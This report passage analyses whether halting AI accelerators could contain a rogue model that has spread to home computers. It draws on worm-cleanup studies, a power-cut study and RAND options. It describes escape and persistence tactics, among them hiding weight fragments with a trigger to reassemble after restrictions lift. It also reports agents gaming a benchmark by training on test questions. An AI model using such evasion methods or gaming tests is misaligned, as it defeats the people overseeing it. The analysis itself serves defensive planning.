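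The table supports the claim that a halt does more against new training, but only for frontier models. If a halt left those 75,296 accelerators running in groups of 16, they could still hold almost 19,000 copies of V4-Flash, as many as if they were all in one building. But they could not train a model like Grok 4, even in two years. The claim is weaker for models in V4-Flash's class, because 34 hidden sites could train one.

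Large companies could train across several of their own sites with much less loss. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A halt would have to reach most of those sites, but they would be large enough for authorities to find easily.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A developer who already has a capable model can improve it by fine-tuning, without repeating pre-training. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples and often needs only a few accelerators. Twenty-nine accelerators, each sustaining 400 trillion FLOP per second, would take 100 days to reach MIRI's proposed post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP.

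Memory can be a greater obstacle. Standard training software needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the corrections and their running averages. A 27-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 430 GB, far more than a gaming card has. A common alternative, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added parameters. This lets one card fine-tune a model that it could not train in full, but limits how much the model can change.

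Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pre-training does, because much of the work is inference. Machines in different places can generate attempts at training problems independently. They can use weights that are two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new version.

The American company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated attempts for the 32-billion-parameter model, and the machines doing inference used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. At 16 bits per parameter, each new version of the model is 64 GB, which takes about 28 minutes to download at the average US speed of 310 megabits per second. An attempt of 50,000 tokens is about 200 KB, so sending it back takes almost no time.

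Prime Intellect used a centralised cluster for its next, larger model, so scattered machines are not yet the obvious choice even for reinforcement learning. Research on decentralised fine-tuning is also at an early stage. *SeedFlood* (2026) tested its method with 16 simulated participants and models of only 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters.

A halt would still interrupt the largest post-training runs, which need many accelerators. But it would do much less to prevent modest improvements to a finished model. The claim that training is easier to stop than inference is therefore strongest for pre-training.

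### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If this continues, a training run the size of Covenant-72B's could produce a model as good as Grok 4 about six years after Grok 4's release. They warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, and that monitoring datacentres would then not be enough.

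Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the necessary computation 7.2-fold. That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A similar advance during a halt could make a limit on training obsolete with little warning.

An accelerator halt would slow this progress, because researchers test most new methods on accelerators, but they could still work on theory and run small experiments. MIRI's agreement would therefore restrict research as well as computing, although Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Rahman assumes that under such an agreement the efficiency of training would improve by 50% a year instead of tripling. It would then take 17 years instead of six before a training run of Covenant-72B's size could match Grok 4.

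Slower progress has a side effect that helps anyone training in secret. A long training run is worthwhile only if a later run with better methods and hardware will not overtake it. Rahman uses this formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (h + s + i)

Here h, s and i are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. Under the restrictions MIRI proposes, T would be about two years, so a developer with a few hidden chips could keep training for much longer before the result was out of date. Rahman notes that a longer run also gives authorities more time to find it.

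### Whether a surviving model could improve itself

A rogue model that survived a halt could become more effective without any training. It could write better tools and keep notes for later copies, which raised the success rate of small models in Anthropic's experiments. It could also fine-tune its own weights, if it knew how and had enough memory.

Clark describes a test of this skill called PostTrainBench. Researchers gave AI agents one H100 and ten hours to improve a small model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on a chosen benchmark. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Versions of the same small models post-trained by human teams scored 51.1%. The agents were improving quickly, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored only 9.9% about six months earlier. AI companies have since released stronger models.

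Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, and one downloaded a model that people had already fine-tuned. A rogue model would benefit from downloading a better model, although the new model might not share its aims. Training on test questions would not help it, because a higher score would not make it better at hacking or hiding.

This test used ten hours on an H100, which is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 400 trillion FLOP per second. A server processor with matrix units, sustaining 40 trillion FLOP per second, would take just over four days to do the same computation. One without them, at 5 trillion, would take about a month. Stopping every accelerator would therefore slow such experiments but not prevent them.

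Reinforcement learning might improve a rogue model's hacking skills in particular, because a program can check whether an attack worked. The model could install vulnerable software on machines it already controlled and practise there without alerting anyone. Ten thousand gaming PCs running a 27-billion-parameter model at 66 tokens a second each would generate more than a million 50,000-token attempts a day. One or more machines with much more memory would have to update the weights, and the PCs could do little else while practising.

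Training a large successor from scratch would be much harder. If each gaming card sustained 100 trillion FLOP per second, 10,000 cards could in theory do as much computation in 29 days as V4-Flash's pre-training used. But at 16 bytes per parameter, the 284-billion-parameter model would need 4.5 TB of memory during training, or about 142 cards for each copy. If each card were available 99% of the time, all 142 would be available at once only 24% of the time. Software can redirect work around missing machines, but nobody has shown this on home computers with a model near that size. Even if it worked, the rogue model would have to keep thousands of cards running at full power for months instead of using them immediately to run copies of itself.

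After a halt, the more realistic danger is that the same model gradually improves. This could still matter a great deal if the model was only slightly too unreliable to spread.

### Before and after a dangerous model exists

If no one has trained a dangerous model yet, a halt to training can prevent one from existing for as long as the halt lasts. The halt need not interrupt inference, so hospitals and businesses could keep using current models. MIRI argues on this basis that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". It is hard to know when to act, because researchers cannot reliably predict which training run will produce dangerous abilities. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also says governments may do little until AI has caused substantial harm.

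A halt by one country would delay new training only briefly. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By Raschka's comparison in December 2026, the leading Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the leading American one, so the delay might now be half as long.

If the dangerous model already exists but only its developer has the weights, a much smaller halt can work, like the one OpenAI carried out on its own systems after the Hugging Face incident. It can stop every copy of the model and any further training of it. Other developers may still be only months from training a similar model, and stopping them would require the broader limits that MIRI proposes.

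Restricting only training is no longer enough, particularly if the model can do AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that such a model could develop more efficient algorithms that make up for restrictions on hardware. A developer that stopped its training runs but kept using the model for research could therefore speed up the development of a more dangerous successor.

Once the weights have spread to other people's machines, a halt can reduce what the model does but cannot undo its release. Limits on training are still useful because they hold back stronger models and large-scale post-training of the escaped model. They would also slow improvement in the models that home computers can run.

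These benefits require restrictions that last for years, but an emergency halt might have to end within days or weeks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* outlines a plan called Last-minute Wake-up, which would begin with an emergency shutdown and follow it with worldwide monitoring of AI computing. Without the monitoring, developers would reload their checkpoints and resume training as soon as the accelerators came back on.

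## Finding and removing the copies that a halt does not reach

A datacentre halt leaves copies on home computers and ordinary servers running, so somebody has to find each machine, disconnect it, fix the flaw that let the model in and delete the weights. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response to a rogue model into two stages. Containment stops the model from operating freely, and threat neutralisation removes the danger so that the restrictions can end. An accelerator halt only contains the model. Gruetzemacher warns that if authorities lift it before they have neutralised the threat, they will face the same uncontained threat as before.

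### Locating the copies

Investigators can recognise an infected machine mainly by its network traffic. When a copy attacks a server, the server logs an internet address, which an internet provider can usually match to a customer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists this kind of tracing and tools that recognise AI-written text as methods, but warns that the search could prove "effectively impossible".

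A network address may lead only to an intermediary. Criminals hide where their traffic comes from by using botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. A home router can pass on a model's commands even if it is far too small to run the model. A copy that is idle, or working on something that needs no connection, may send no suspicious traffic.

A halt stops the datacentre copies, so investigators have less hostile traffic to sort through, and the remaining traffic is more likely to lead to a surviving copy. But the surviving copies work more slowly after a halt, so each leaves fewer traces per day.

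Investigators also have to establish that a rogue model is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that if an AI was responsible, it had already spread too widely for any response to work well. A halt could provide a clue, because an attack that slowed sharply when the accelerators stopped must have depended on them. That would not rule out human attackers, who use AI too.

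### How long Conficker lasted

Computer worms provide the best evidence on how long it takes to clean up scattered machines. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had only just fixed. In January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked the fix. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used almost six years of records to measure how quickly the number of infected machines fell.

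Defenders cut the worm off from its authors fairly quickly. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 new web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's authors needed to register only one of those addresses, so a coalition that included Microsoft and the companies that manage web addresses had to register or block all of them. A later version of the worm generated 50,000 a day. The coalition made two mistakes in March 2009 but otherwise kept control. Infected machines then contacted the coalition's servers every day, which gave it a nearly complete record of the machines' internet addresses.

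Cleaning the machines took far longer. The number of infections peaked around the end of 2010, and at the start of 2011 the worm was on more than five million computers. Asghari and colleagues found that the number then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week:

machines left = machines at the peak × e^(−0.009 × weeks)

The 0.009 is the median for the 62 countries compared, equivalent to a fall of 37% a year. The fall ranged from 23% a year in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected in 2014, years after the worm's creators had abandoned it. Asghari said in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that the remaining users "might remain infected forever."

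At the median rate, 10,000 infected machines would fall to about 6,300 after one year and 93 after ten. It would take almost 20 years for the number to fall to one.

Several countries had set up national centres to speed up the cleanup of infected machines. The centres collected the machines' addresses and passed them to internet providers, who were supposed to contact their customers. Germany's centre also offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with such centres cleaned up Conficker faster than others. Internet providers may have ignored the warnings because Conficker was no longer doing anything. They would probably take a dangerous AI model more seriously, so it could be removed faster.

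Conficker also resisted removal by turning off Windows updates and blocking access to security companies' websites. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, noted that some organisations had cleaned their machines but found them infected again after a restart. The group wrote a "vaccination" program to keep the worm from returning.

### Why Mozi survived its kill switch

Mozi, which appeared in 2019, is a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. Infected devices pass instructions and copies of the malware directly to one another, so there are no central servers to seize. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, used this network to send an update that shut the malware down, and many people thought Mozi was finished.

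*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports about 12,500 infected devices on an average day during ten months of monitoring the botnet in 2025. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 a day in 2019 and around 17,000 in 2022, so by this measure the kill switch had little lasting effect. Nobody appeared to be running the botnet any more. The malware did not change during the study, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022.

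Half of Mozi's infections ended within about ten hours, and the average was 49 hours. Mozi survived because it kept infecting devices, including some that had just recovered, as fast as it lost them. Mohammed and colleagues think that people keep connecting old, insecure devices to the internet. On one Pakistani provider's network, the number of infected devices they saw rose from 4 to 1,014 after September 2025.

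Conficker persisted mostly on machines that nobody had cleaned, whereas the set of devices infected with Mozi kept changing. Deleting the malware was not enough to end Mozi, because the devices still had the flaws that had let it in.

### How a rogue model differs from a worm

These worms are small programs, usually well under a megabyte, and need very little computing power. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter is more than 10,000 times larger, and most devices on the internet lack the memory for it. Mirai, another botnet, controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices at its peak, but most were devices such as cameras and routers, which could not hold even a small language model.

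It is also harder to hide a running model from the computer's owner. An RTX 5090 gaming card can draw 575 watts. Running at full power all day, it would use nearly 14 kilowatt-hours, almost half of what an average American home uses in a day. The fans would be noisy and games would run badly. To be less noticeable, the model could run only at night, but it would then lose more than half of its output.

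Replacing lost machines would therefore be much harder for a rogue model than for Mozi. If its copies would double every three days without losses, but each lasted only 49 hours on average, their number would halve in less than three days. A model that found machines their owners rarely checked, such as neglected office servers, could last much longer.

In other ways a model would be harder to remove than a worm like Conficker. Conficker's creators had abandoned it, so nobody changed the worm in response to the cleanup. A model could notice that it was losing machines and try a different way in, as Guan and colleagues' worm did after failed attacks. A model also would not need to contact predictable addresses for instructions, as Conficker did, so defenders could not find its copies by registering those addresses.

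A model split across several machines is easier to interrupt, because disconnecting any one of them stops the whole copy.

### Disconnecting machines and preventing new infections

Internet providers are best placed to act against copies on home computers. Most machines infected with the Conficker worm were on the networks of ordinary consumer providers, which can identify a customer and quarantine the connection. A copy on a disconnected PC can keep computing, but it can no longer attack anyone or send its weights elsewhere. Providers can quarantine connections as easily during a halt as at any other time, if they know which customers to disconnect.

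Software companies can meanwhile fix the flaws that the model uses to spread, which makes cleaning more effective even if the fixes don't remove existing copies. Suppose the copies double every three days and two-thirds of the vulnerable machines then receive a fix. If each copy finds new targets only a third as often, the doubling time becomes nine days. The number of copies can then grow only if each survives for more than 13 days on average, instead of 4.3.

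A halt helps most by slowing the spread of the surviving copies, which gives defenders longer to issue and install fixes. Getting fixes onto every machine can take months, as it did with the Conficker worm. Defenders may have to disconnect or replace old devices whose manufacturers no longer issue updates.

If the rogue model is open-weight, websites should also stop offering its weights. Otherwise the model can copy itself by downloading them from a public site, as some agents did in the experiments by Air and colleagues. The 13.5 GB file for a 27-billion-parameter model downloads in about six minutes at the average American speed of 310 megabits per second. If the model has to send the file from an infected home computer at 20 megabits per second, the transfer takes 90 minutes, and the internet provider has a better chance of noticing.

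Halting accelerators doesn't stop people from downloading a model, because the servers that store its files don't need accelerators. Cutting the power to the whole datacentre would take those servers offline too. A website can delete the files in minutes, but thousands of people may already have them, and some will share them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* therefore recommends limiting the release of dangerous models. It also mentions research into models that run only on particular hardware, but rates the technology as far from ready.

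The same paper suggests making it harder for a model to get help and money. Companies that rent out servers, process payments or offer online work could check that their customers are real people. Governments could run campaigns to discourage people from cooperating with rogue AI systems. A halt makes it easier to check customers who rent servers, because companies can concentrate on those renting ordinary servers with a lot of memory.

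### The Brown University study of cutting power

Colgan and colleagues, whose October 2026 study came from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examined whether US authorities could stop a rogue model by cutting off its electricity. They describe six increasingly drastic responses and explain why each might fail:

| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the model | Developer or company using it | The model hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
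| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Datacentre operator | The operator refuses, is compromised or does not respond, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies and internet exchanges | They miss a connection, or the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
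| 6 | Cut the electricity supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the model uses computers abroad |

Cutting the power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise response. Colgan and colleagues think it would be most useful against a moderately dangerous model on hardware that investigators can identify. In their example, a company licenses the weights of a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a datacentre. The model breaks into a few hundred organisations and demands payments disguised as consulting fees, while giving the company false logs. The original developer cannot shut it down. This is situation B, and the model has not yet reached any home computers.

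The study identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. Among them, the model may be hard to locate, it may be unclear who has the legal authority to act, and backup power may keep a datacentre running, as it did in two recent incidents when datacentres lost their grid connections. If the companies involved refused to help, the government would realistically have to go to court. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American electricity law does not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in this kind of emergency. By the time a court ordered the disconnection, the model might have copied itself elsewhere.

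Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a model can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They add that some agents already seem able to move to almost any device. That is plausible for a small open-weight model, or for an agent that consists of a few text files and calls a commercial model. It is much less likely for the largest models, which Air and colleagues note may need specialised infrastructure.

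A wider accelerator halt would partly solve this problem. If only one datacentre loses power, the model can move to accelerators in another, but if most accelerators have stopped, it has to find an ordinary machine with enough memory and run more slowly there. The wider halt would help only if it began before the model left. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should order a halt instead of how to carry it out.

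Of the last four responses in the table, only disconnecting the machines from the internet might suit a model on thousands of home computers. Utilities could cut power to whole neighbourhoods, but that would cut off many unaffected homes to reach a few infected ones, and laptops would keep running on battery.

### RAND's three global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three measures that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice against a model that had spread around the world. It concludes that none of them is reliable.

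#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a piece of metal one centimetre long. That could destroy small electronic components, but a building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse about tenfold.

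Each warhead would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The warheads could not all explode at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

The pulse would make sense only if it destroyed enough equipment and hurt the AI more than it hurt people, and if other nuclear powers believed that they were not under attack. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold. The pulse would also damage the computers and power grids that people needed to fight any surviving copies. An accelerator halt would not make a pulse safer, but it would leave less reason to consider one, because it would stop the most powerful hardware without destroying it.

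#### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet:

- The large companies that carry traffic between networks could stop announcing the routes to them. Most of the internet would become unreachable, but the US government would need control of nearly all these companies, many of them abroad, at the same moment.
- The organisations that run the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could turn them off. Nine of the twelve organisations are based in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable model could use the numerical addresses directly.
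- Workers could physically disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, and the undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would find other routes.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the model, and people would then have to organise the cleanup without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also lose services they depend on.

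A partial shutdown could still make it much harder for a model to spread, because its weights are large. Over a connection reduced to one megabit per second, a 13.5 GB file would take 30 hours to send. A page of commands would still arrive in a fraction of a second, so existing copies could keep coordinating. Combined with an accelerator halt, a partial shutdown would confine most surviving copies to the machines they were already on. It would also delay the security fixes those machines needed.

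#### AI that fights AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue model. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread between computers and use up the processing power the model needs. The other, hunter/killer AI, would break into infected machines and delete the model.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more promising than the other two options, but nobody has built them. To defeat a capable rogue model, a hunter/killer program might need so much freedom that people could lose control of it as well. Digital vermin would slow down innocent people's computers and might be hard to remove afterwards. Even the Mozi kill switch, a much simpler program that could reach devices through the botnet's own update system, did not completely eliminate the botnet.

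Vermeer suggests that a hunter/killer AI could win because it would have whole datacentres to run on, while the rogue model would have to gather computing power from scattered devices. A general accelerator halt would remove this advantage unless the authorities exempted some datacentres. Gruetzemacher would use such programs only after containment, since they may take too long to stop an attack in progress. Operators could then restart a few secured datacentres to run them while the rest stayed off.

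### Clearing machines before the halt ends

An operating-system company could search millions of home computers for copies of the weights by including a detection tool in its regular updates. Microsoft used such a tool against the Conficker worm. A large weights file is easier to spot than a small worm, although quantizing it changes its contents. If the rogue model has open weights, the owner may have downloaded the file legally, so the tool would also have to check what was running the model and who had installed it.

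Copies that are not running are harder to find. Gruetzemacher describes how a rogue model could prepare for a shutdown by dividing its weights among many home devices and leaving a small program to monitor the news. When the program found reports that authorities were lifting the restrictions, it would reassemble the model and give it a prompt written in advance. The model would have needed access to a great many devices before the shutdown, and Gruetzemacher accepts that the reassembled model might run extremely slowly, but it would have learned from its failed escape.

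Replacing all the affected equipment would give almost complete confidence that the model was gone. This would be affordable for 10,000 known computers. If nobody knew which computers were affected, it could mean replacing every computer and network device in a country, which Gruetzemacher thinks governments would consider only after an enormous disaster.

A cleanup at Conficker's median rate would remove less than 4% of the infected machines during a four-week halt. Even if governments cleaned machines ten times as fast, about 70% would still be infected when the halt ended. Extending the halt until every home computer was clean would leave hospitals and businesses without AI for years.

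Authorities could instead bring datacentres back gradually once they could keep the surviving copies out. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" so that operators could check them before normal work resumed. In this mode, operators could fix known flaws, cancel old credentials and search each site for stored weights before allowing its accelerators to run. Internet providers and software companies could then use AI in the datacentres that had passed these checks to help them continue cleaning home computers.
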